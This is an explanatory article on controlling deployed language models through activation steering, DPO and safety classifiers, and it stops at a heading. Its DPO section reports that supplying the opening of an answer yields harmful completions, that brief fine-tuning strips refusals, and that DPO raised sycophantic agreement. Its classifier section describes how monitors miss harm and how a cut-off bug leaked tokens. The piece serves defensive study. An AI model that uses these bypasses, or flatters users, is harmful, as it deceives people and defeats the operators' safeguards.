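# Controlling deployed language models: activation steering, safety classifiers and preference tuning compared

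## What does a language model server do, and where can it be controlled?

A large language model is a program that continues text. The operator, the company or team that offers the model to users, usually runs it on a server with one or more graphics processors (GPUs). After launch, the operator often wants the same model to behave differently, such as by giving fewer dangerous answers, refusing less often without need, or using a different tone. The simplest method is prompting, or adding instructions to the text that the model receives. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) retrains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training. A safety classifier is a second program that checks the model's input and output. Activation steering changes the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it runs, without changing the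 weights.

The overhead of these methods depends heavily on how the server works. A busy server runs dozens of requests together on the same GPU, and much of its speed comes from shortcuts that are valid only under certain assumptions about the model's computation. A control that adds almost no overhead in a laboratory test with one user can add a lot on a real server if it breaks one of those assumptions.

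### One request from start to finish

One example of a deployed language model is Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about eight billion weights. It fits on a single modest GPU and is often used in research on serving. In *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving*, Anwar and Keshvadi (2026) ran it on a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

The server splits a user's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an 8B model in which this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. A token's vector between two layers is called its hidden state. Each layer computes a correction to the hidden state and adds it. After the last layer, the server converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary,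 and uses the scores to pick the next token.

Almost everything inside a layer treats each token separately. Attention is the exception, as Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, set out. At every position $i$ the layer computes three vectors from the hidden state: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, and the output is a weighted average of the values:

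$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} \propto \exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Information therefore travels between tokens only through keys and values, and only forwards. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the server stores them in GPU memory for as long as the request runs. This store is the KV cache. Without it the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

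A request has two phases. Prefill sends all the prompt tokens through the layers at once, fills the KV cache and yields the first output token. Decode then produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Each step feeds the newest token through all 32 layers and appends its keys and values to the cache. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces this loop through the code of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine. The engine selects which requests to run, runs them through the layers once (a forward pass), samples a token for each request, and checks whether any answer has reached an end marker or a length limit. When an answer is finished, the engine frees that request's part of the cache.

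### Why servers batch

A GPU does arithmetic much faster than it fetches numbers from its memory. During prefill this hardly matters, because each weight that the GPU fetches serves hundreds or thousands of prompt tokens. During decode for a single user, the GPU fetches every weight in the model to produce one token. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calculates the limit that memory speed sets for Nvidia's H100. Reading 80 GB at 3.3 TB per second takes 24 milliseconds, so a model that fills the card's memory can give one user at most about 42 tokens per second.

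The way out is to serve many users in the same step, since one read of the weights then does for all of them. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives the minimum time for a decode step with $B$ requests, as long as memory is the bottleneck:

$$t_{\min} = \frac{B \times (\text{KV cache per request}) + (\text{size of weights})}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

The weights appear once whatever the batch size, but the KV cache appears $B$ times because each request has its own. The same text works through an example for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on eight of Google's TPU chips, assuming a KV cache five times smaller than the original. (Llama 3 shrinks its cache the same way, by having several attention heads share keys and values.) With one request, a step takes at least 4.17 ms and the machine produces 240 tokens per second. With 64 requests, a step takes 17.04 ms and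 the machine produces 3,757 tokens per second, so each user waits about four times as long for a token and the operator gets nearly sixteen times the output. With the original, larger cache, the machine reaches only 788 tokens per second at a batch of 16, beyond which memory runs out.

On that TPU, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 240 tokens per step. In decode, that means 240 simultaneous users, each with a separate cache, and few live services have that many. Below that point, as Gordic notes, computing ten tokens can take nearly the same time as computing one. So a GPU in decode usually has spare arithmetic capacity but very little spare memory, which affects every control that adds work to the server.

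### Three shortcuts and their assumptions

Serving engines get their speed from a handful of optimisations. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) observe in *ORIGAMI* that each one relies on some property of the forward pass staying constant. Three of these optimisations matter most here.

Simple batching makes early requests wait for late ones and short answers wait for long ones. Orca, a research system from 2022, made scheduling decisions at each model step instead of once per request. In this method, called continuous batching, finished requests leave after every step and new ones join, so a new request waits for one step instead of a whole batch, as Kwon and colleagues describe. They then addressed the remaining problem of wasted memory. Servers at the time reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for each request, long enough for the longest answer it might get, and only 20.4 to 38.2 per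 cent of the cache memory held real keys and values. Their method, PagedAttention, divides the cache into small blocks and allocates them as the text grows, much as an operating system pages memory. vLLM, which began as the engine for this method, delivered two to four times the throughput of earlier systems at the same latency.

In continuous batching, the engine stacks the tokens of all requests as rows of one matrix. If three users are each in the middle of an answer and a fourth has just sent a 200-token prompt, the next step of Llama-3.1-8B can process a matrix of 203 rows and 4,096 columns. Position numbers and masks confine each row's attention to its own request. vLLM and SGLang can split a very long prompt into chunks over several steps, because everyone else's next token has to wait for the step to end. The assumption is that every row goes through the same operations and that no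 user's rows affect another's, so code that applies a control to only one customer has to locate that customer's rows.

Other users' requests can still affect an answer through rounding errors. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the size of the batch changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which slightly changes the sum in floating-point arithmetic. Occasionally this changes which token is selected, and the rest of the answer diverges. The paper cites hosted models whose scores on a task differed by up to 70 per cent between supposedly identical runs. Without repeated runs, anyone comparing a model's behaviour before and after a change may mistake this noise for an effect.

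CUDA graphs, the second shortcut, reduce the time between GPU operations. One decode step consists of many short operations, and the CPU normally launches them one by one, which can take a noticeable share of the step. A CUDA graph is a recording of the whole sequence that the engine replays with a single launch. The recording has a fixed size, so an engine with 31 tokens to process adds one dummy token and uses the graph for 32. Its memory addresses are also fixed, because the graph contains the actual locations of the weights and the KV cache (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Foundry*). Each replay can use new values at those locations, but it must use the same operations, shapes and addresses.

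Ordinary Python code does not run during a CUDA graph replay, according to LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026), so a research script that tries to intervene in the model by attaching a Python function to a layer has no effect on a replayed step. Decode suits recording well because each request contributes one token and only the number of requests varies. Prompts also vary in length, so engines have commonly run prefill without graphs. SGLang now records prefill in segments by default, with normal execution between them for operations that are hard to record. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this made prefill 1.70 times as fast as running without graphs. vLLM's *CUDA Graphs* describes a similar default, with one full graph for pure decode batches, partial graphs for other batches, and normal execution if no graph fits.

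The third shortcut, prefix caching, reuses the KV cache of a beginning that several prompts share. Prompts very often share a beginning because operators put the same instructions before every conversation. Anwar and Keshvadi cite measurements on five agent and long-context workloads in which 85 to 97 per cent of prompt tokens also occurred in at least one other request. They calculate that the spare memory of their 24 GB card holds at most 15 requests of 4,096 tokens each. If 90 per cent of every prompt is a shared beginning that the engine stores once, the limit rises to 139 requests.

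Prefix caching relies on the same opening tokens always producing the same keys and values. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how the engine divides the prompt into blocks and gives each full block a fingerprint computed from the block's tokens, all the tokens before them and a few extras. One extra is the identity of any LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the weights, because different adapters produce different keys and values from the same text. Anything else that changes hidden states for only some requests must also be part of the fingerprint, or one user's request may reuse keys and values computed by a differently configured model.

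### Where each control acts

Prompting changes the model's input tokens. The operator writes instructions in a system prompt, which precedes the user's message, and leaves the model and the server unchanged. With prefix caching, the server processes a shared system prompt once and reuses its keys and values, though it still reads them at each decode step. Prompting is the baseline for the other methods, because there is little reason to build anything else where a paragraph of instructions reliably produces the desired behaviour. However, models sometimes fail to follow instructions, and determined users find ways to get around them.

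DPO changes the model's weights before serving starts. The training data are prompts with two responses each, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model called the reference model. Unlike older methods, DPO does not first train a separate reward model to score responses. It produces either a full set of new weights or a LoRA adapter, which the operator can keep separate from the base model or merge into it. After a merge, the server performs the same operations as before with different weights, so the merge does not impair any of the three shortcuts.

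A classifier determines what happens to the text without changing the model's computation. It is usually a guard model, a separate language model or smaller text classifier that checks whether a prompt or response breaks a policy. The server can then block the exchange or substitute a refusal. An activation probe is a small classifier that does the same job by reading the protected model's hidden states, which the server computes anyway. Google already uses probes to detect misuse in its Gemini products, according to Blum and colleagues.

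Steering acts on the hidden states. In its basic form the server adds a fixed vector at one or more layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $v$ is the steering vector (a direction that strengthens or weakens some behaviour) and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The server can also add the vector only when a condition is met. In an example from Blum and colleagues, the server compares the hidden state at layer 12 with a stored vector that marks a certain kind of request, and if the two are similar enough, it adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23. Later layers compute their keys and values from the altered hidden states, so steering also affects later tokens through the KV cache. A steered request therefore cannot correctly reuse a shared prefix cached from an unsteered request.

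### Five yardsticks

A fair comparison sets each control against the same server without it, on the same traffic.

| Yardstick | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Latency | Added time to the first token and added inter-token latency (the time between one output token and the next), in milliseconds, at a stated load |
| Memory | GPU memory that the control occupies, both the fixed part and the part that grows with each request |
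| Reversibility | Time and steps needed to restore the earlier behaviour, and whether the restoration is exact |
| Granularity | The smallest unit that can have its own setting (server, customer, request or token), and how far behaviour outside the target changes |
| Update cost | Data, labour, GPU time and interruption of service between the decision to change a behaviour and its first use |

Latency is the easiest of these to misreport. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) puts typical reading speed at 6 tokens per second, so a reader may never notice a few extra milliseconds per token. The operator may notice them sooner as a drop in throughput, the number of tokens the server produces per second across all requests. Near full load, a small difference in throughput can cause a large difference in latency. Anwar and Keshvadi compared two engines whose throughput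 differed by 4.6 per cent and found a 12.3-fold difference in median time to first token. The slower engine's throughput had dropped just below the rate at which requests arrived, so its queue kept growing. If latency is reported without load and throughput, a control's effect can therefore look negligible or severe depending on when it was measured.

A guard model or an adapter also takes up memory that the KV cache could otherwise use, and a smaller cache means the server can handle fewer users at once.

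Granularity covers both how narrowly a control can be applied and how little it affects beyond its target. A control can apply to a single request and still be blunt. For example, steering against one habit may also make the model worse at arithmetic. For classifiers, a useful measure of bluntness is the refusal rate, the share of traffic that the classifier blocks, because most refusals on ordinary traffic are false alarms.

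The time an update takes includes getting the change onto the running server as well as any training. If a change forces a restart, the engine has to record its CUDA graphs again, which Liu and colleagues report takes from tens of seconds to several minutes. Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model with 235 billion parameters, took ten minutes in all to start up. Their system, which uses saved graphs, cut that to 3.9 seconds.

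## How does direct preference optimisation change a model?

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a reward model to score answers. It then repeatedly has the language model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the language model's weights to raise the score. DPO replaces both stages with one, which trains the language model on previously collected comparisons of answers.

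### From comparisons to a loss

Each training example is a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In the original method, the starting model generates both responses and people choose between them. The starting model has usually already been trained to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Learning from choices requires an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every response a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and makes the choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

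$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

People are equally likely to pick either of two responses with equal rewards, but if one response's reward is higher by 1, they pick it 73 per cent of the time.

RLHF then looks for a model $\pi$ that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. The objective is

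$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's own answers, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that the reward model scores too highly.

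The problem has an exact solution. Written out, the objective is the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under $\pi$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimisation of the average of $\log\big(\pi / (\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})\big)$. That would itself be a KL divergence if the denominator summed to one over all responses. So Rafailov and colleagues divide the denominator by its sum, $Z(x)$, and get a proper probability distribution:

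$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The objective is now to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are identical. The best model is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

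Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. DPO avoids it by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a preference probability that depends on two language models and nothing else. DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$. Let $\rho(y)$ be a response's log-ratio, $\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is positive if training has made the response more likely. Minimising the following loss, in which $m$ is the pair's margin, makes the recorded choices as probable as possible:

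$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\big)$$

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data determine the rewards. But a real dataset has only two of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt, and the loss doesn't directly constrain the others.

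### One pair, worked through

This example uses $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and a pair of responses partway through training. The preferred response has a log-ratio of +2, so it is about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model. The rejected response has a log-ratio of −3, so it is about one-twentieth as likely as under the reference model. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.474. At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was log 2 ≈ 0.693.

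The gradient shows how hard this pair still pulls on the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The weight $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start and about 0.378 for this pair. A pair that the model ranks the wrong way round, with a margin of −2, would have a weight of 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a loss that raised one log-probability and lowered the other without this weight, and the resulting model summarised forum posts by repeating the word "when".

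Log-ratios of −5 and −10 give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.474, although the preferred response is now about 150 times *less* likely than before training.

Values of $\beta$ do not carry over well between training recipes. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a DPO run with $\beta = 5$ on the 7B version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Values can differ partly because some implementations average log-probabilities over a response's tokens, while the original DPO method adds them up.

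### What training needs in memory

Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 16 GB of memory at two bytes per weight. To train all the weights, a common set-up with the Adam optimiser also stores a gradient for every weight (16 GB), a more precise copy of the weights (32 GB), and running averages of the gradient and its square (64 GB in total). This brings the total to 128 GB, excluding the intermediate results kept for computing gradients. The reference model adds another 16 GB, but it needs no gradients or optimiser states because it never changes.

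That second copy is easy to avoid. The reference model contributes one number per response, the response's total log-probability, and the responses are known in advance. The trainer can therefore run the reference model over the dataset once, save the scores and unload the model. For 200,000 pairs, the scores take up less than 2 MB. The published code of Rafailov and colleagues accepts them as plain numbers. RLHF cannot compute its reference scores in advance because its responses are generated during training.

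Gradients and optimiser states are a much larger burden, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) removes most of it. The method, from *LoRA* (2021), freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The correction has $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ trainable numbers instead of $n_{\text{in}} n_{\text{out}}$, where $W_0$ has $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns, and the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$. At rank 8, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Rank-8 corrections to all the attention matrices of Llama-3.1-8B have about 6.8 million numbers in total, and their gradients and optimiser states take up roughly 0.1 GB. The frozen model still has to be in memory, which limits the saving. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trainable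 parameters 10,000-fold but GPU memory only threefold.

With LoRA, the trainer doesn't need a separate reference model, which would nearly double the memory for weights. Switching the adapter off leaves the original model, so the trainer can score a response with the adapter off and then again with it on. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, used a set-up that permits this. They trained one adapter for each human value they wanted to weaken, such as achievement or security, with the original model as the frozen reference. If the adapter already contains earlier fine-tuning, switching it off removes that fine-tuning from the reference model too, so the operator has to merge the earlier adapter into the weights first.

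DPO has no setting like the steering strength α that can be adjusted after training. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) varied the intensity of an emotion by changing the number of training steps, so each intensity required its own saved adapter.

### Merged weights and separate adapters

Merging an adapter adds the product $BA$ to $W_0$. The new matrix has the same shape as the old one, so the merge adds no latency. However, each merged variant is a full 16 GB model. Subtracting $BA$ may not restore $W_0$ exactly, because the addition involved rounding, so recovering the exact original weights requires the original file.

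The rank-8 adapter above takes up about 14 MB when stored separately from the base model. The server computes $W_0h$ as before and adds $B(Ah)$, which requires two small extra multiplications at every adapted matrix. One copy of the base model can then serve customers with different adapters, with an overhead that depends on how the engine batches their requests. An adapter works properly only with the base model it was trained on, so replacing the base model means training the adapter again.

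### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, and it often falls while the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called this likelihood displacement and reproduced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings such as "yes".

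The proposed explanation starts with how the model scores each possible next token, which is by comparing the hidden state with a vector stored for that token. DPO pushes the hidden state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Subtracting one vector from the other largely cancels what the two words share, including their negative sense, so the remaining direction can favour a word with the opposite meaning. For longer answers, a similar effect depends on how alike the hidden states of the two responses are.

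DPO can make a model less safe. When Razin and colleagues used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, the share that the model refused fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the training pairs whose preferred and rejected responses had the most similar hidden states prevented this drop, and worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss.

Later work has confirmed the pattern but not settled its cause. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred response's probability rises slowly at first and then declines, while the rejected response's probability falls throughout training. Its theorem also identifies pairs of similar responses as the ones at risk. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead suggests interference between examples. An update on a single pair moved both probabilities in the intended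 directions, but with many pairs, updates for one prompt also changed the probabilities of related responses to other prompts. Interference cannot be the whole cause, since Razin and colleagues saw displacement with a single pair. The two results may be compatible, because the single-pair test in the sampling-quality paper lasted only one gradient step, and the decline tends to come later.

Researchers are still looking for a loss without this tendency. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) studies which penalties could replace the KL term while keeping the optimisation tractable and stable. An operator can at least detect the problem with little extra computation, because training already computes the log-probability of every preferred response. If that number falls steadily, the next step is to check which responses are gaining probability.

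### Changes that stop after the first few words

Safety training tends to change the opening of a response much more than the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of harmful requests. When they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent. A model can therefore become much safer by learning little more than how to begin its answers. The safety-trained models seemed to have done this, since their predictions on harmful answers differed from the base models' mostly over the first few tokens.

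Attackers can exploit this by writing the start of the answer themselves. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of a harmful answer's opening, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50 per cent. Later fine-tuning can also quickly undo such training. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful completions from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, so an operator who only wants to change its tone may weaken them by accident.

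The chat models in these tests had been through SFT and RLHF, so the results are not direct evidence about DPO, but there is good reason to expect the same from it. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a large drop for the "Sure" that opens a rejected response widens the margin for the entire response. This shrinks the gradient weight for every later token too. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for both SFT and DPO. Under its assumptions, training mainly changes predictions for the early tokens and leaves later ones close to the base model's.

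Direct measurements suggest that DPO does affect tokens beyond the opening of a response, but only weakly, and that a different training schedule can strengthen the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, mean suppression was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for a version that trained in stages. The staged version also held up better when attackers supplied the opening of the response. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. It proposes having the model assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies, which moves most of the learned change to the tokens around that decision.

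### Where developers use DPO now

By late 2026 DPO was one optional stage in a longer process. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work, where a program can check the result. Some also skip it where no such check exists. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, improves open-ended answers through reinforcement learning with a reward model, so the feedback applies to the model's current answers. A DPO dataset is fixed, so it cannot be adjusted for faults that appear during training.

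Two open-model projects have kept DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning, mainly to improve ability. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, found that further imitation of answers from Qwen3-32B made their reasoning model worse. The same answers became useful again when paired with much weaker ones from Qwen3-0.6B. This follows *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), according to which the gap in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer. No human had to judge the pairs: for 200,000 prompts, the larger model's answer simply counted as the preferred one. The 7B model's scores after each stage were:

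| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

DPO accounted for nearly all of the gain in programming but slightly lowered the scores for MATH and instruction-following. Reinforcement learning then raised both above their pre-DPO levels. DPO's effect also depends on where the preference pairs come from. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a mixed preference dataset raised the average score of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct by 3.18 points, while datasets that each used only one strong and one weak model raised it by 0.55 points on average.

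AMD trained Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on the same kind of pairs. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report that their first DPO run left the model less accurate than it was after SFT, which did not happen with a conventional model. They suspected that the mechanism that spreads tokens evenly over the experts was the cause. When they turned it off, the share of tokens that went to a different top expert than before DPO fell from 54 to 5 per cent, and DPO improved the answers without harming reasoning.

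Benchmarks like these can miss changes in a model's manner. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agrees with a user. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Preference pairs built from a strong and a weak model produced more sycophantic agreement than pairs judged by a GPT model. The strong-weak method is the cheaper way to collect preferences, but this side effect was not visible in its labels.

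## How does a separate safety classifier decide and act?

A safety classifier usually gives an exchange a score, and the server acts if the score crosses a threshold. Because the protected model stays the same, the effectiveness of this control depends on how accurate the score is and how quickly it arrives.

### From text encoder to activation probe

The smallest classifiers that read text are encoders, which are language models that don't generate text. BERT, the best-known family, comes in versions with 110 million and 340 million weights, compared with eight billion in Llama-3.1-8B. A final layer turns the encoder's summary of a prompt into a number between 0 and 1. Attention in an encoder runs in both directions, so each token's vector also depends on later tokens. This works well for a finished prompt but badly for a response that is still being generated, because each new token changes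 the vectors of all the earlier ones and the encoder has to process the whole text again.

A generative guard model is usually larger and writes its verdict as text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one from Alibaba's Qwen team. Its input contains the task, a list of harm categories, the conversation and the required output format. It labels the content "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and names the harm category. When classifying a response, it also reports whether the protected model refused. An operator who wants a score can use the probability of the token "unsafe".

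The Qwen team trained its guard model on 1.19 million labelled samples. Some came in pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the model would not learn to treat "make" as a warning sign. The team also trained a strict and a lenient classifier on one half of the data, ran both on the other half, and labelled texts controversial where the two disagreed. The operator can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

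If a guard model needs the complete response, a service that shows text as the model writes it must either hold the response back until the check is over or show text that may turn out to be harmful. A streaming classifier instead judges the response so far. Qwen3Guard's streaming version has an extra layer that gives a verdict at every token. According to *SentGuard* (2026), single tokens are too small a unit because verdicts on fragments are unstable and cause frequent false alarms, especially in long reasoning where the evidence builds up gradually. *SentGuard*'s classifier checks each completed sentence while the model keeps writing, and only checked text is released. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) keeps a score for every token but trains the classifier to forecast whether the response will become harmful. Its trigger is "debounced", so a momentary high score does not stop a response.

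All these designs run a second network over the text. An activation probe avoids that by reusing the protected model's hidden states, and the simplest kind is linear:

$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = u^\top \psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, taken from one layer or concatenated from several; $u$ and $b$ are learned parameters; and $p_t$ is the estimated probability of harm. A probe on all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 weights and needs about 262,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for a guard model with eight billion weights. But a probe works only with the model it was trained on, and the serving engine must expose hidden states at runtime.

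### Open guard models in 2025 and 2026

Most open guard models are general language models with further training. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields, lists several. Meta built Llama Guard 3 from Llama-3.1-8B, and WildGuard is Mistral-7B trained on about 87,000 labelled examples in 13 risk categories. Aegis Guard has a "defensive" and a "permissive" version, each a LoRA adapter on the first Llama Guard, so operators can choose strict or lenient moderation by switching adapters.

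The Qwen team compared guard models on seven English test sets of prompts and seven of responses. The scores below are average F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe texts that the model flags. A perfect score is 100.

| Guard model | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 70.4 | 62.2 |
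| NemoGuard, 8B | 82.9 | 78.1 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7B | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B, strict mode | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B, strict mode | 85.6 | 83.6 |

The team's own averages for Qwen3Guard on prompts are higher, at 88.1 for the 0.6B version and 89.3 for the 4B version, because the team used the better mode's score on each test set. A live service has to choose a mode without knowing which will do better. In a single mode, even the 8B version averages about 86 on prompts, slightly behind PolyGuard. On responses, Qwen3Guard leads either way, and its 0.6B version beats guard models more than ten times its size, which is useful when the guard model has to fit on a busy GPU.

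Some of the differences come from the test sets. Qwen3Guard 8B scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, but 68.9 and 82.8 on ToxicChat. The people who labelled these sets used different standards for what counts as unsafe, so a high score partly reflects how closely a guard model's policy matches the test's. An operator with a different policy needs its own test examples.

### Thresholds, false alarms and actions

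Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also causes more false alarms. Because harmful requests are rare, most flags can be false alarms even with a good classifier. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags 95 per cent of harmful requests and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million requests, it flags 95 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine flags in ten are wrong.

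For this reason, operators often choose a false-alarm rate they can tolerate and set the threshold to match it on harmless traffic. Another method is to weight each kind of error. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. One classifier can also have many thresholds. *PGuard* (2026), a guard that reads the hidden states of models for text and images, has separate thresholds for each harm category, for prompts and responses, and for inputs with and without images.

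Streaming makes calibration harder because a single high score at any point can stop the response. Longer conversations give more chances for a mistaken high score, so the false-alarm rate per token is a poor measure of how often users get interrupted.

Once the score crosses the threshold, the server can block the prompt or stop the response partway through. Blocking the prompt saves all the computation a response would take, but some conversations become recognisably harmful only when the model starts to answer. Stopping the response covers those cases, though the user keeps any text already shown unless the server holds each token until its score arrives. The cut-off also needs testing. During tests of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a response.

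The server can also escalate the exchange to a stronger classifier, so that a false alarm by the weaker one uses some extra computation instead of causing a refusal. Or it can let the response through and record the exchange for review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check at Anthropic. After each response, the server appends a short instruction, and the model writes a compact assessment of the conversation with a priority score for human reviewers. This takes few extra tokens because the conversation is already in the KV cache. On Claude Fable 5, the assessments flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. The false-alarm rate was 1 per cent, which is workable for a review queue but would be too high for automatic refusals.

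### Constitutional Classifiers

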